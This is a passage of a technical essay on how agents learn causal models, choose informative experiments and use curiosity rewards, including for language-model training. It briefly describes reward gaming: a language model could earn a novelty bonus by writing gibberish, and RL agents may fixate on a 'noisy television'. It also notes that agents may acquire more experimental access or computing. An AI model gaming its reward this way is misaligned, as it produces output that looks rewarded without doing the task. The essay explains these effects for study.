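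Empowerment ignores the value of outcomes. A device that could paint a wall any of 1,000 colours would give an agent about ten bits of empowerment, even if the agent did not care about the colour. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) prefers the reward-based measure of power from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which reflects the value of outcomes. But a sensor can never increase an agent's power by this measure, because the agents in those models can already observe everything.

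### What a robust agent must have learned

None of this shows that a capable agent has to understand causes, since it might do well with correlations alone. In the gene example, an agent that only had to predict Y from X in untouched cells would be right 90% of the time whichever gene was in control.

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that correlations are not enough for an agent that has to cope with many changes to its environment. Their agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and the state of the world. Someone intervenes on the environment, for example by suppressing X or by choosing one of several interventions at random. The agent knows what the intervention was and has to decide well without retraining. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

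The proof uses the points at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose the agent wins 1 if it correctly guesses whether Y is active. With probability q someone suppresses X, and otherwise they activate Y. When q is low, the agent should guess "active". The agent should switch to "inactive" when q passes 5/9 if X controls Y, but should never switch if Y controls X. An agent that switches at q must be acting as if suppressing X leaves Y active with probability 1 − 1/(2q). An observer who knows what the agent wants can therefore work out this probability from its choices.

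Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, an observer could use such choices to reconstruct the full causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility. The result requires the agent to decide optimally after every intervention in a large set. If the agent has a little regret, the reconstructed model is approximate, with errors roughly proportional to the regret, and may leave out weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to decide well after any of these interventions.

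The result shows that the agent's behaviour contains the same information as the model. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, it does not show how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does so at all.

Richens and Everitt assumed that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the world that matter to its utility, which is true of a diagnosis but not of a treatment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends their theorem by removing this assumption. The method still requires substantial knowledge. In an earlier version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), the observer has to know all the variables, the agent's utility function and the direct effects of its decision, and the agent has to be optimal.

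Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent faces many goals in one unchanging environment and can achieve those with many steps, its choices must encode accurate probabilities for what each action will do. For an outcome with probability 0.5, an agent that succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 201 steps must encode that probability to within about 0.07. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned these probabilities.

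Richens and colleagues also found that pursuing new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with a changed environment. An agent that knew what each of its actions does to the two genes together could bring about any state it wanted without knowing which gene controls the other. It would go wrong only if someone else interfered with one of the genes.

These results assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the approach to agents that see only part of it. To do well on average across suitable prediction tasks, such an agent must remember enough to tell apart past events that call for clearly different predictions. Nayebi also shows that an agent's behaviour generally does not reveal what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, even when it reveals exactly what each action would do. *What Must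 Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that enter a new environment without being told what has changed. They have to infer the change from their own experience, so they first need observations that reveal it.

### What this implies about an agent's data

An agent cannot learn which causal model is correct if its training data and prior assumptions fit more than one. Richens and Everitt note that training on many tasks may reward an agent for learning the causal model, but the agent will fail if the data cannot identify it. Suppose an agent has watched only untouched cells and must guess Y when q is 0.8. The better guess depends on whether X or Y is in control, which the agent cannot learn by watching more untouched cells. If X is in control, guessing "active" wins 28% of the time, while guessing "inactive" would win 72%. If Y is in control, guessing "inactive" wins 40% of the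 time, while guessing "active" would win 60%.

The agent does not have to do the experiments itself. It could read a paper by someone who suppressed X, or find records from cells in which a mutation had disabled X. A system trained on scientific papers has the results of many interventions without ever having had an actuator. The agent needs new experimental access, or people willing to run the experiment, when nobody has tried the relevant intervention and existing knowledge does not predict the result.

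Richens and colleagues expect such gaps to limit general agents, because real environments are complex, open and hard to predict. An agent that cannot learn an accurate model in advance will have to learn some of it while it works, no faster than its environment responds.

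## How to choose the most informative experiment

An agent that can run its own experiments has to decide which one to run. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure for comparing them, meant for cases where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". It is the expected information gain, the average fall in entropy that a result will bring. For an unknown θ and a result y,

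EIG = H(θ) − Σ P(y) × H(θ given y)

where each possible experiment has its own probabilities for y. Written out, this is the average of log₂ [P(θ given y) / P(θ)], or equally of log₂ [P(θ and y) / (P(θ) × P(y))]. The second form, the mutual information, treats θ and y alike, so the two can change places:

EIG = H(y) − Σ P(θ) × H(y given θ)

A good experiment is one whose result the agent cannot predict now but could predict if it knew the answer to its question. Tossing a coin fails this test because knowing the answer would not help the agent predict the toss. If every available experiment has the same amount of noise, the agent should choose the one whose result it is least able to predict. In *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Loredo applied this rule to a simulated search for a planet's orbit around another star.

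### Eight parts and one fault

Suppose a machine has eight parts and exactly one is faulty, each with equal probability. The agent's uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. It can test any group of parts together, and the test shows for certain whether the faulty part is in the group. A test of four parts is equally likely to come out either way, so it yields 1 bit. A test of one part finds the fault only an eighth of the time, and yields

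(1/8) × log₂ 8 + (7/8) × log₂ (8/7) = 0.375 + 0.169 = 0.54 bits

The agent should therefore test four parts together, then two of the four that could still be faulty, then one of the last two. Three tests always find the fault. No plan could guarantee this with two, because two yes-or-no results can distinguish only four possibilities. Testing one part at a time takes 4.4 tests on average and may take seven.

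Now suppose the agent has time for only one test before the machine must run. One part is a valve whose failure would cost 100, while a fault in any other part would do no harm. A new valve costs 10. Without a test, the agent should replace the valve, because keeping the old one would cost 100/8, or 12.5, on average. If it tests the valve alone, it needs a new one only an eighth of the time, which costs 1.25 on average, so the test is worth 8.75. If it tests the valve together with three other parts, it will replace the valve whenever the fault is in that group. This happens half the time and costs 5 on average, so the test is worth only 5.

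| Parts tested together | Bits about which part is faulty | Bits about the valve | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve alone | 0.54 | 0.54 | 8.75 |
| The valve and one other | 0.81 | 0.29 | 7.50 |
| The valve and three others | 1.00 | 0.14 | 5.00 |
| One other part alone | 0.54 | 0.03 | 1.25 |

The most informative test is no longer the most valuable, and two tests that each yield 0.54 bits differ sevenfold in value.

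One remedy is to ask a narrower question. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) points out that the unknown can be almost anything the agent can simulate, such as a future prediction. An agent that counted only bits about the valve would test the valve alone. But the number of bits still doesn't reflect the stakes. Like the 55% oil test, the test of four parts would be worth nothing if a new valve cost 60, because neither result would justify buying one.

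Decision-directed design instead ranks experiments by the value of information. Lindley's broader 1972 theory allows for this by letting the experimenter assign any utility to the data and subtract the cost of collecting them. Information gain is then one of many possible utilities, and a sensible one for an agent that does not yet know what decisions it will face.

In *Active Inference with People*, Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) combine the two approaches by adding a term for useful outcomes to the expected information gain. They looked for which of 15 trivia questions best separated people with a college education from people without one, and asked each person five. In simulations using recorded answers, their method picked the right question up to about three times as often as a design that asked every question equally often. The result depended on how much weight the method gave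 to usefulness, and with too much it could settle early on a poor question.

### One experiment at a time

When an agent can run several experiments, the standard method is greedy. The agent calculates the expected information gain of each experiment it could run next, runs the one with the highest expected gain, updates its probabilities and repeats.

Gautheron and colleagues tried this with 200 people recruited online. The aim was to measure each person's knowledge with as few of 15 trivia questions as possible. They assumed that

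P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

and began without knowing how difficult the questions were. After each answer, their program updated its estimates and asked whichever question had the highest expected information gain. It stopped when no question was expected to yield at least 0.04 nats, or about 0.06 bits (a nat is 1.44 bits). People answered 9.9 questions on average. The earliest participants answered nearly all 15, because their answers also showed how difficult the questions were.

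Gautheron and colleagues measured how much information the shorter quiz lost by replaying the method on the answers of people who had completed all 15 questions. Using an average of 9.6 questions per person, the method kept 96% of the information about their ability, more than the same number of randomly chosen questions did.

Choosing experiments greedily can fail when one is useful only as preparation for another. Suppose an agent has two tests left to find out whether a sample is acid or alkaline, which it considers equally likely. It has a dye that turns red in one and blue in the other, but it does not know which colour means acid. Neither testing the dye on the sample nor testing it on a known acid gives any information about the sample by itself, but doing both settles the question and yields a full bit. The agent also has paper strips that are right 80% of the time. The first strip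 would yield 0.28 bits, so a greedy agent will use two strips and end up with 0.46 bits.

### Learning to plan a series

The agent could avoid this mistake by comparing complete plans, but there are usually too many. With ten possible experiments, two possible results for each and ten steps, there are about ten trillion possible sequences of experiments and results.

In 2021 Adam Foster and colleagues introduced Deep Adaptive Design, which does the planning before the experiment starts. A neural network takes the experiments and results so far as its input and gives the next experiment as its output. The designers train it entirely on simulations. In each one, they draw a true answer from the agent's starting probabilities, let the network choose a whole series of experiments, and simulate the results. They then score the history. Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Step-DAD*, use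 the score

log [P(history given the true answer) / average of P(history given each candidate)]

where the candidates are the true answer and 1,023 random alternatives. The score is high if the history fits the truth much better than it fits the alternatives. Training raises the average score for the complete series, so the network can learn to begin with an experiment that reveals little but makes a later one more informative.

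A fixed network has to work for every history that might occur. Hedman and colleagues' method, Step-DAD, pauses partway through the real experiment, updates the probabilities on the actual results and retrains the network for the remaining steps. They compared the methods on three simulated tasks. These were locating a hidden source from ten noisy measurements of its signal, which weakens with the square of distance; learning how steeply a person discounts delayed payments, using 20 questions; and learning someone's preferences between baskets of goods, using ten questions.

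| Total information gain (nats) | Hidden source | Delayed payments | Baskets of goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.61 | 2.25 | 2.49 |
| Series fixed in advance | 3.95 | 2.52 | 9.28 |
| Greedy choice | not tested | 4.45 | 13.33 |
| Deep Adaptive Design | 7.04 | 4.78 | 10.18 |
| Step-DAD | 7.76 | 6.71 | 13.88 |

For the hidden source, the best fixed series was barely better than random measurements, so nearly all the benefit came from reacting to results. Step-DAD added 0.72 nats, or about one bit, which is like halving the remaining possibilities once more. Planning did not always beat greedy choice. On the baskets, where abrupt jumps in the model made the network hard to train, greedy choice clearly beat Deep Adaptive Design, and Step-DAD's lead over greedy choice was within the margin of error.

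Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, trained such networks for systems that keep changing during the experiment, again in simulation. In one system, a tank of growing microbes, the network set the feed rate every hour for 14 hours. Its estimates of two growth constants had errors about 30% smaller than those from the best fixed schedule. Another version tested whether too much food slows growth. The network learned to start with a burst of feed, which raised the food to a level where any slowing would show, and to time the rest of the feeding based on what happened next.

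In 10 of 5,000 runs, misleading early readings led the network to stop feeding the microbes. The microbes then used up their food, and these runs produced poor estimates. Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu attribute these failures to too little training.

Another test used an electric motor that needed a new voltage every 10 milliseconds. A trained network chose one in 24 microseconds. A simple greedy method that recalculated at every step typically took 7.4 milliseconds, and by the last steps it was too slow to keep up. The network was faster because its computing was done earlier, during hours of training on a supercomputer's graphics processors.

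### Why good designs take so much computing

Even one step of planning can take a lot of computation. To calculate the information gain from a result, the agent has to know how probable that result was overall, which means averaging over every possible answer. Most realistic problems have no formula for this average, so the agent has to estimate it by simulation. It might draw 10,000 possible answers and simulate a result for each, then draw another 100 answers per result to estimate how probable that result was. This method, nested Monte Carlo estimation, needs a million calculations to assess a single experiment. Comparing 1,000 experiments would take a billion, and a greedy agent has to repeat the comparison after each result.

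Precision is expensive too. With N simulated results and M further draws for each, the average squared error is roughly

a/N + b/M²

where a and b depend on the problem. The amount of computing is proportional to N × M, and the best way to divide it is to make M proportional to the square root of N. Making the estimate ten times as precise then takes 1,000 times as much computing, compared with 100 times for ordinary simulation.

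For decades this kept the theory of design largely out of practical use. Loredo explained in 2004 that researchers had concentrated on problems simple enough to solve with formulas, where good design often gains little. Rainforth and colleagues describe several ways around the problem. One is to train an approximation of how probable each result is and reuse it, so that the total number of simulations is the sum of the two stages instead of their product. In theory this restores the ordinary rate, though the approximation is rarely exact.

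Computing power and laboratory access are therefore often complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. Ten measurements of the hidden source yielded 3.61 nats of information when chosen at random and 7.76 when chosen with a great deal of computing. Without any measurements, the same computing would have yielded no information. So an agent that acquires a laboratory may want more processors to choose which experiments to run.

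This is not always so. An agent with only one question to answer can use computing to reduce the number of experiments it needs, as the quiz program did. If an agent can easily run every test, careful design may not be worth the effort.

### When the model is wrong

All these methods use a model of how results depend on the unknown, both to predict what each experiment will show and to judge how much the agent would learn from it. Such a model can represent uncertainty about the quantities in it, but not about whether it is the right kind of model. If the model is wrong, the agent may keep running similar experiments that it mistakenly considers informative.

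Rainforth and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent that assumes one quantity changes in a straight line with another. Under that assumption, the most informative measurements are always at the two ends of the range. Suppose the yield of a chemical reaction is highest at 50°C and equally low at 0°C and 100°C. The agent will test only at 0°C and 100°C. It will find the same yield at both, and more tests will only make it more certain that temperature makes no difference. An agent that chose temperatures at random would also fit a nearly flat line, but it would at least get the average yield right.

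*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 tests each. The true relationship was a curve. Choosing tests by expected information gain gave accurate predictions sooner than choosing at random when the model allowed for a curve, but gave worse predictions than random choice when the model assumed a straight line. The harm grew with the error in the model.

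Assuming ten times the actual noise removed the harm, almost entirely by making the predictions more cautious rather than by changing which tests the agent chose. The same assumption would make an agent with a correct model learn less from each result.

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the problem as a game. The experimenter chooses an experiment, and an imaginary opponent then chooses how the world really works, within a fixed distance of the experimenter's model, so as to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The experimenter picks the experiment that does best in this worst case. The solution also changes how the agent should update:

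P(θ given y) ∝ P(θ) × P(y given θ)^α

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is ordinary updating, and near 0 the agent learns almost nothing. If a result is ten times as likely under one theory as under another, then at α = 0.5 it shifts the odds by a factor of only about 3.2.

In a simulated comparison of two groups whose success rates varied more than the model allowed, the typical error fell from 0.106 with ordinary design to 0.071 with α at about 0.1. In a simulated straight-line problem where extreme errors were more common than the model assumed, the typical error fell only from 0.257 to 0.247. The experimenter has to choose α in advance, and a poor choice reduces the benefit.

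In that second problem the true relationship really was a straight line, so the result says little about cases like the chemical reaction. If the agent's uncertainty and the measurement errors both follow normal distributions, the robust information gain from one test works out as

½ log (1 + α × s²/σ²)

where s² is the variance of the agent's estimate of the true yield at that temperature and σ² is the variance of the noise. Whatever the value of α, this is highest where the agent is least sure of the yield. For a straight line that is always at one end of the range. The robust agent would be less confident that temperature made no difference, but it would still never test at 50°C.

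A more flexible model that allows for curves would solve this problem, but only if someone thought to use it. Gautheron and colleagues recommend comparing predictions with results while the experiment is running. Halfway through their quiz, they sorted the program's predictions by probability and found that people had answered correctly about as often as predicted. But this check covers only the experiments an agent runs, and the predictions for 0°C and 100°C would pass it.

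Sloman and colleagues suggest mixing in some exploratory tests. For the reaction, one test near 50°C would probably be enough to show that the straight line was wrong. An agent that doubts its model therefore has reason to run some experiments that are nearly worthless by its own calculations, and to want more experimental access than those calculations imply it needs.

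## Curiosity as a reward and as a calculation

An agent that picks experiments by their expected information gain needs a question and a model of how each result would bear on that question. A reinforcement learner often starts with neither. It changes its policy in response to rewards, so it has nothing to learn from until the first reward arrives.

In a simple example, an agent must get through a corridor of 20 doors, each with two handles. The wrong handle sends it back to the start, and the only reward is behind the last door. An agent that pulls handles at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and each extra door halves its chances. Many learners mostly take the action that has worked best so far and occasionally try a random one. This strategy doesn't help before the first reward, because no action has yet worked better than any other.

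The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard example. The player has to climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull and reach a key before scoring any points. DeepMind's 2015 program DQN played many Atari games about as well as a professional games tester, but it scored zero on this one.

Training a language model to solve mathematics problems can fail in the same way. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem, a program marks them, and training makes the answers with above-average marks more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will get at least one right answer in a group of 16 only 1.6% of the time.

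One remedy is to add an intrinsic reward, which the agent receives for exploring or learning and not for its task:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The designers choose β. If it is too small, the agent may never reach the task reward, and if it is too large, the agent may keep exploring long after it has found it.

### Rewarding error, novelty and learning

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an agent should learn to predict what it will observe next, and receive a reward whenever its prediction is wrong. A large error suggests that the agent does not yet understand that part of its world. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues applied this idea to video games with the reward

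(η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences and η is a constant. The features are numbers that a neural network computes from each image. Pathak and colleagues trained this network to work out, from two successive images, which action the agent had taken between them. The network therefore had reason to keep whatever the agent's actions affect and to drop details such as leaves moving in the wind.

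With no reward from the game itself, their agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It got stuck at a pit that takes a precise series of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. The agent never saw the far side, so no prediction error from there could reward it for crossing.

Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded novelty more directly in 2018, with a method called random network distillation. They took a neural network f with random weights that never change, and trained a second network g to copy its output on everything the agent saw. The reward for an observation s is

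‖g(s) − f(s)‖²

The copy is accurate for familiar scenes and inaccurate for scenes unlike any the agent has met, so the reward fades as the agent gains experience. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the method needs no knowledge of the task, which makes it a natural baseline for comparison. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the method averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for an average human player and about 3,700 for the best comparable earlier method. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which used a related reward, became the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari collection.

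VIME, a method that Rein Houthooft and colleagues published in 2016, rewards information gain. The agent gives a probability to each possible setting θ of its model of the world, and its reward is the distance that an observation moves those probabilities:

Σ P(θ after) × log₂ [P(θ after) / P(θ before)]

On average this equals Lindley's expected information gain, but it is never negative after a single observation, whereas the fall in entropy can be. The encouraging drug test in the earlier example raised the agent's entropy, yet this formula would give a reward of 0.32 bits. A neural network has too many settings for an exact calculation, so VIME uses an approximation. In simulated control problems that gave a reward only at the goal, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill, agents using VIME found rewards that agents exploring at random rarely or never reached.

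Schmidhuber's own later proposals reward compression progress. The agent stores its past observations as compactly as it can, and its reward is the number of bits it saves by improving its model:

bits needed with the old model − bits needed with the new model

*Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (Steunebrink, Koutník, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2013) defines how interesting an input is by this rate of saving. Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 digits that alternate between 0 and 1. It needs 1,000 bits to store them before it notices the pattern and perhaps 20 afterwards, so the discovery earns a reward of about 980 bits, and further study earns nothing. A thousand random 0s and 1s earn no reward, because they need about 1,000 bits however long the agent studies them.

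Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions affect what it later observes. It can also serve as an intrinsic reward, but it rewards control rather than learning.

### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for every wrong prediction has a reason to seek out things that nobody can predict. The standard illustration is a television showing random static. In another study from 2018, Burda, Pathak and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent a remote control that switched the screen to a random picture. The agent then took far longer to learn its way to the goal. Pathak's features could not filter out the television, because the agent's own action changed the picture.

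The formula for expected information gain explains what goes wrong. Rearranged, it is

uncertainty about the next observation = expected information gain + average noise

Noise here means the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how its world worked. An agent that seeks out whatever it can least predict cannot distinguish the two terms on the right.

Suppose a room contains a television that shows one of 1,024 pictures at random, and the agent knows that all are equally likely. The room also contains a closed drawer, which is equally likely to hold a red ball or a blue one, and an unfamiliar coin, whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1.

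| Action | Uncertainty about the observation (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the television | 10 | 0 |
| Open the drawer for the first time | 1 | 1 |
| Open the drawer again | 0 | 0 |
| Toss the coin for the first time | 1 | 0.28 |
| Toss the coin after 50 heads and 50 tails | 1 | 0.007 |

An agent that seeks uncertainty will watch the television forever, while one that seeks information will ignore it, open the drawer, and toss the coin until it learns almost nothing from further tosses.

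This depends on the agent knowing that the pictures are equally likely. If it began with no idea how often each one appears, the first picture would give it about 0.6 bits of information about those frequencies, and it would have to watch roughly 70,000 pictures before one more gave it less than 0.01 bits. Even an agent that seeks only information can spend a long time watching noise if there are enough useless facts to learn about it.

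Random network distillation solves part of the problem. The fixed network's output depends only on the current image, so a television with a few channels stops being rewarding once the agent has seen them all, even if the agent never learns to predict which channel comes next. A television that keeps producing new images can stay rewarding.

Rewarding an agent for progress in prediction, instead of for error, should completely solve the problem of noise, since an agent makes no progress at predicting noise. But the agent has to estimate its progress from noisy data, which can be hard. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) report in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that plain prediction error was the best reward in WorldLLM, a system whose language model keeps and revises hypotheses about its surroundings. Rewarding progress worked less well because the estimates of progress were poor.

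### Agents that seek only knowledge

Theorists have studied agents that have no task. AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, takes the actions with the highest expected reward across all computable environments. It gives simpler environments more weight, as in Solomonoff induction. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau replaced the reward with the goal of exploring the world completely. Such an agent doesn't need a teacher to supply rewards, and never has to choose between exploring and collecting them.

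Let ξ be the probability that the agent gave to an observation just before making it. An entropy-seeking agent receives

−log₂ ξ

and so prefers whatever it thought least likely. An information-seeking agent instead receives the fall in the entropy of its beliefs about which environment it is in. If nothing in the world happens by chance, seeking entropy works well. An agent that cannot predict the next observation must then be unsure which environment it is in, and will learn something by looking. Once chance enters, a surprise may teach it nothing.

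Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) showed in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that the information-seeking agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead into traps it could never leave. Avoiding traps makes sense for an agent whose only goal is to learn, since being stuck would usually end its chances of learning anything else.

Aslanides (2016) built small working versions of these agents for the thesis *AIXIJS* and ran them in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid, with a source of random observations next to the starting square. The entropy-seeking agents stayed and watched the source, while the information-seeking agent explored as usual. The agents' programs differed only in the line that defined what each one valued.

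A second experiment removed the noise source. One square held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time, and the agents had 200 steps to explore. Aslanides tested two kinds of entropy-seeker, one with reward −log₂ ξ and the other with −ξ.

| Share of the maze explored | Information-seeker | Entropy-seeker, −ξ | Entropy-seeker, −log₂ ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the maze and that it has one dispenser | 77% | 66% | 66% |
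| Agent has to learn about every square separately | 99% | 87% | 73% |

In the easier version, an agent that had found the dispenser had nothing left to learn. The information-seeker then had no reason to prefer any action and wandered at random. The entropy-seekers stayed at the dispenser, because its irregular payouts were the only unpredictable thing left. When the agents had to learn about each square, the information-seeker kept exploring after finding the dispenser. The 73% partly reflects a technical problem. The reward −log₂ ξ has no upper limit, so the planning program tended to seek ever less likely events.

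Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) stress in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that agents like these are models of rational behaviour, not practical learning methods. No program can calculate exactly what the ideal versions would do. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), a program can get closer and closer to a nearly optimal policy, but nobody could tell when it had reached one.

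### Curiosity rewards for language models

Since 2025, researchers have adapted curiosity rewards to the training of language models. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) matches several of the new methods with older ones, but notes that it is not obvious what should count as novel for a language model. Two solutions to a problem may differ in every sentence and still use the same idea.

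Dai and colleagues first tried counting. They converted each solution into a short code and planned to reward rare codes, but most solutions ended up with the same code or a neighbouring one. They then rewarded solutions that the model itself considered improbable:

bonus = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token given the tokens before it)

where T is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the solution. This creates a noisy television inside the model, which could earn the bonus by writing gibberish. Dai and colleagues therefore capped the bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward. If the cap is one half, a correct answer worth 1 can earn at most 1.5, and a wrong answer worth −1 can do no better than −0.5.

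The bonus raised a four-billion-parameter model's average score on four sets of mathematics problems from 48.2% with ordinary training to 50.6%. When the bonus stayed at full strength throughout training, the average was still 48.2%. The best schedule used a strong bonus early in training and then removed it abruptly. The bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, a difference that disappeared during ordinary training.

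Another of their bonuses is closer to information gain. Several estimators, each trained on a different sample of the model's attempts, predict how well a partial solution will turn out, and the model gets a larger bonus where their predictions disagree more. This disagreement shrinks as the estimators train on more data. With 16 estimators, the average score rose from 46.5% to 48.6%.

Other work differs mainly in what it rewards. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards improbable steps in the model's reasoning, with a penalty that stops a few very unlikely tokens from dominating. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) includes a version of random network distillation that measures novelty in the model's internal activity. For agents that act over many steps, *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalizes observations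 that add nothing to what the agent knows about its surroundings.

Amayuelas and colleagues object that most of this is not curiosity. A bonus like Dai's rewards variety in what the model writes, and the model can earn it without learning anything about how the world responds to its actions. They would call an agent curious only if it meets four conditions:

- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
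- It improves those predictions from what it observes during the task.
- It chooses actions partly for how much it expects them to improve the predictions.
- It keeps the improvement after the observations have left the model's limited working text.

For example, an agent testing hypotheses about a new material could be curious if it chose each experiment by its expected information gain, but not if it tested them in arbitrary order. Amayuelas and colleagues say that a few systems already come close to this. AutoDiscovery prompts a language model for its degree of belief in a hypothesis before and after a test on real data, and uses the change to guide its search.

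The objection is fair for agents that investigate something outside themselves. It is weaker for mathematics, where the problem statement already determines the answer. There, the model's decision is limited by computation, and more varied attempts may be enough.

Amayuelas and colleagues suggest a test for whether an agent acts in order to learn. When several actions are about equally good for the task, the agent should prefer the most informative one, and this preference should disappear when the designers switch off its curiosity reward. An agent that has no curiosity reward can explore very well and still fail this test.

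### Exploring only when it pays

A Bayes-optimal agent treats learning as one more way to earn its ordinary reward. Like Feldbaum's controller, it plans over its beliefs, so it explores whenever it expects to gain more reward from what it learns than it gives up by exploring.

Suppose the agent has T pulls to divide between two levers. Lever A pays 0.5 every time. Lever B pays either 1 every time or nothing every time, and the agent gives probability 0.3 to its paying. Trying lever B once gives up 0.2 on average, but if lever B pays, the agent gains an extra 0.5 on every later pull. Trying it first is therefore worthwhile if

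0.3 × 0.5 × (T − 1) > 0.2

which is true for three pulls or more. With only one or two pulls, the agent never touches lever B. The information gain from trying it is 0.88 bits however many pulls are left, so an agent with a large enough curiosity reward would try lever B even on its last pull, when the answer can no longer help.

Bayes-optimal agents can stop exploring too soon. Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not always find the best policy, even given unlimited time. As Aslanides explains, the agent eventually decides that its current policy is good enough and that more exploration is not worth the expected loss. Its starting beliefs can also stop it from gathering the evidence that would correct them. An agent that believes every neighbouring square is probably a trap will never move, so it will never find out that the squares are safe. An agent that only observed would not have this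 problem, because the corrective evidence would arrive anyway.

Tor Lattimore proposed one repair in 2013, which adds bursts of pure information-seeking whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. The resulting agent's average performance approaches that of the best policy in the long run. But Aslanides warns against taking such guarantees too seriously. If the world may contain traps, an agent can be sure of meeting this kind of standard only if it is reckless enough to eventually fall into one, and once it is trapped, every policy is equally good.

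Aslanides also reports that in the maze with the dispenser, both entropy-seekers collected more reward than the agent meant to be Bayes-optimal. They did well by accident, because the only source of noise was also the only source of reward, but Aslanides could not explain why the other agent did so badly. Part of the reason may be that Bayes-optimal behaviour is best only on average over all the mazes the agent considers possible, and every run used the same maze. The program also looked only six steps ahead.

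Calculating Bayes-optimal behaviour is usually intractable, but training can approximate it. In 2016, a group at OpenAI and Berkeley and another at DeepMind trained neural networks with memory on many different small tasks, such as sets of levers with unknown payouts. They rewarded the networks only for payouts. Because the best lever differed between tasks, the networks learned to try several levers and then settle on one. The networks still did this on new tasks after training ended and their weights were fixed. Researchers call this kind of training meta-training, or learning to learn.

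A commenter on the online essay *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* described agents that may seem curious to an observer but place no value on information itself. The commenter wrote that these agents learn to explore only if their training environments vary enough to reward it, they can remember what they find, and they have time left to use it.

The commenter adds that a fleet of robots might not look curious at all. Each robot could act on one guess about the world until the guess succeeded or failed, and then the robots could pool their results. This resembles Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, favoring the more probable ones, acts on it for a while and then picks again. Thompson sampling can be slow for one agent, but a fleet could try many hypotheses at once. In 50 runs of Aslanides's maze, a single agent using it never found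 the dispenser in the first 50 steps.

### Would a capable agent be curious?

The essay distinguishes three meanings of "curiosity": something people enjoy for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and investigating until it makes sense. A capable agent probably needs the behaviours, but that does not mean it will have the drive or the enjoyment.

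Yudkowsky and Soares develop this argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book. They argue that an agent could estimate the value of information and investigate when it is high enough, and would then have no reason to give itself a feeling of curiosity. People often overlook this possibility and assume that an AI must either delight in discovery or have no interest in learning anything. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding the feeling to offering someone a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. People already open car doors when they need to drive somewhere, such as to buy groceries, and the pill would not make them better at buying groceries.

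Nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they cannot foresee, such as treasure found by digging up an odd patch of ground out of curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agent could still learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. It might always look into a strange squawking in the bathroom, but check discoloured soil only when that takes little effort, and adjust these rules with experience. They add that human curiosity is a poor guide to useful knowledge. Students often find the physics of lightning dull, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

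Steunebrink and colleagues instead argue that, because real machines have limited energy, time and input, designers should build in a drive to use each of these resources better. Input counts as a resource because no machine can observe the whole world at once, so it has to choose what to look at. Curiosity is their name for the drive to use input better. A curious machine fills gaps in its knowledge before it knows which tasks it will face. This assumes that the world is regular enough for what the machine learns now to help with later tasks.

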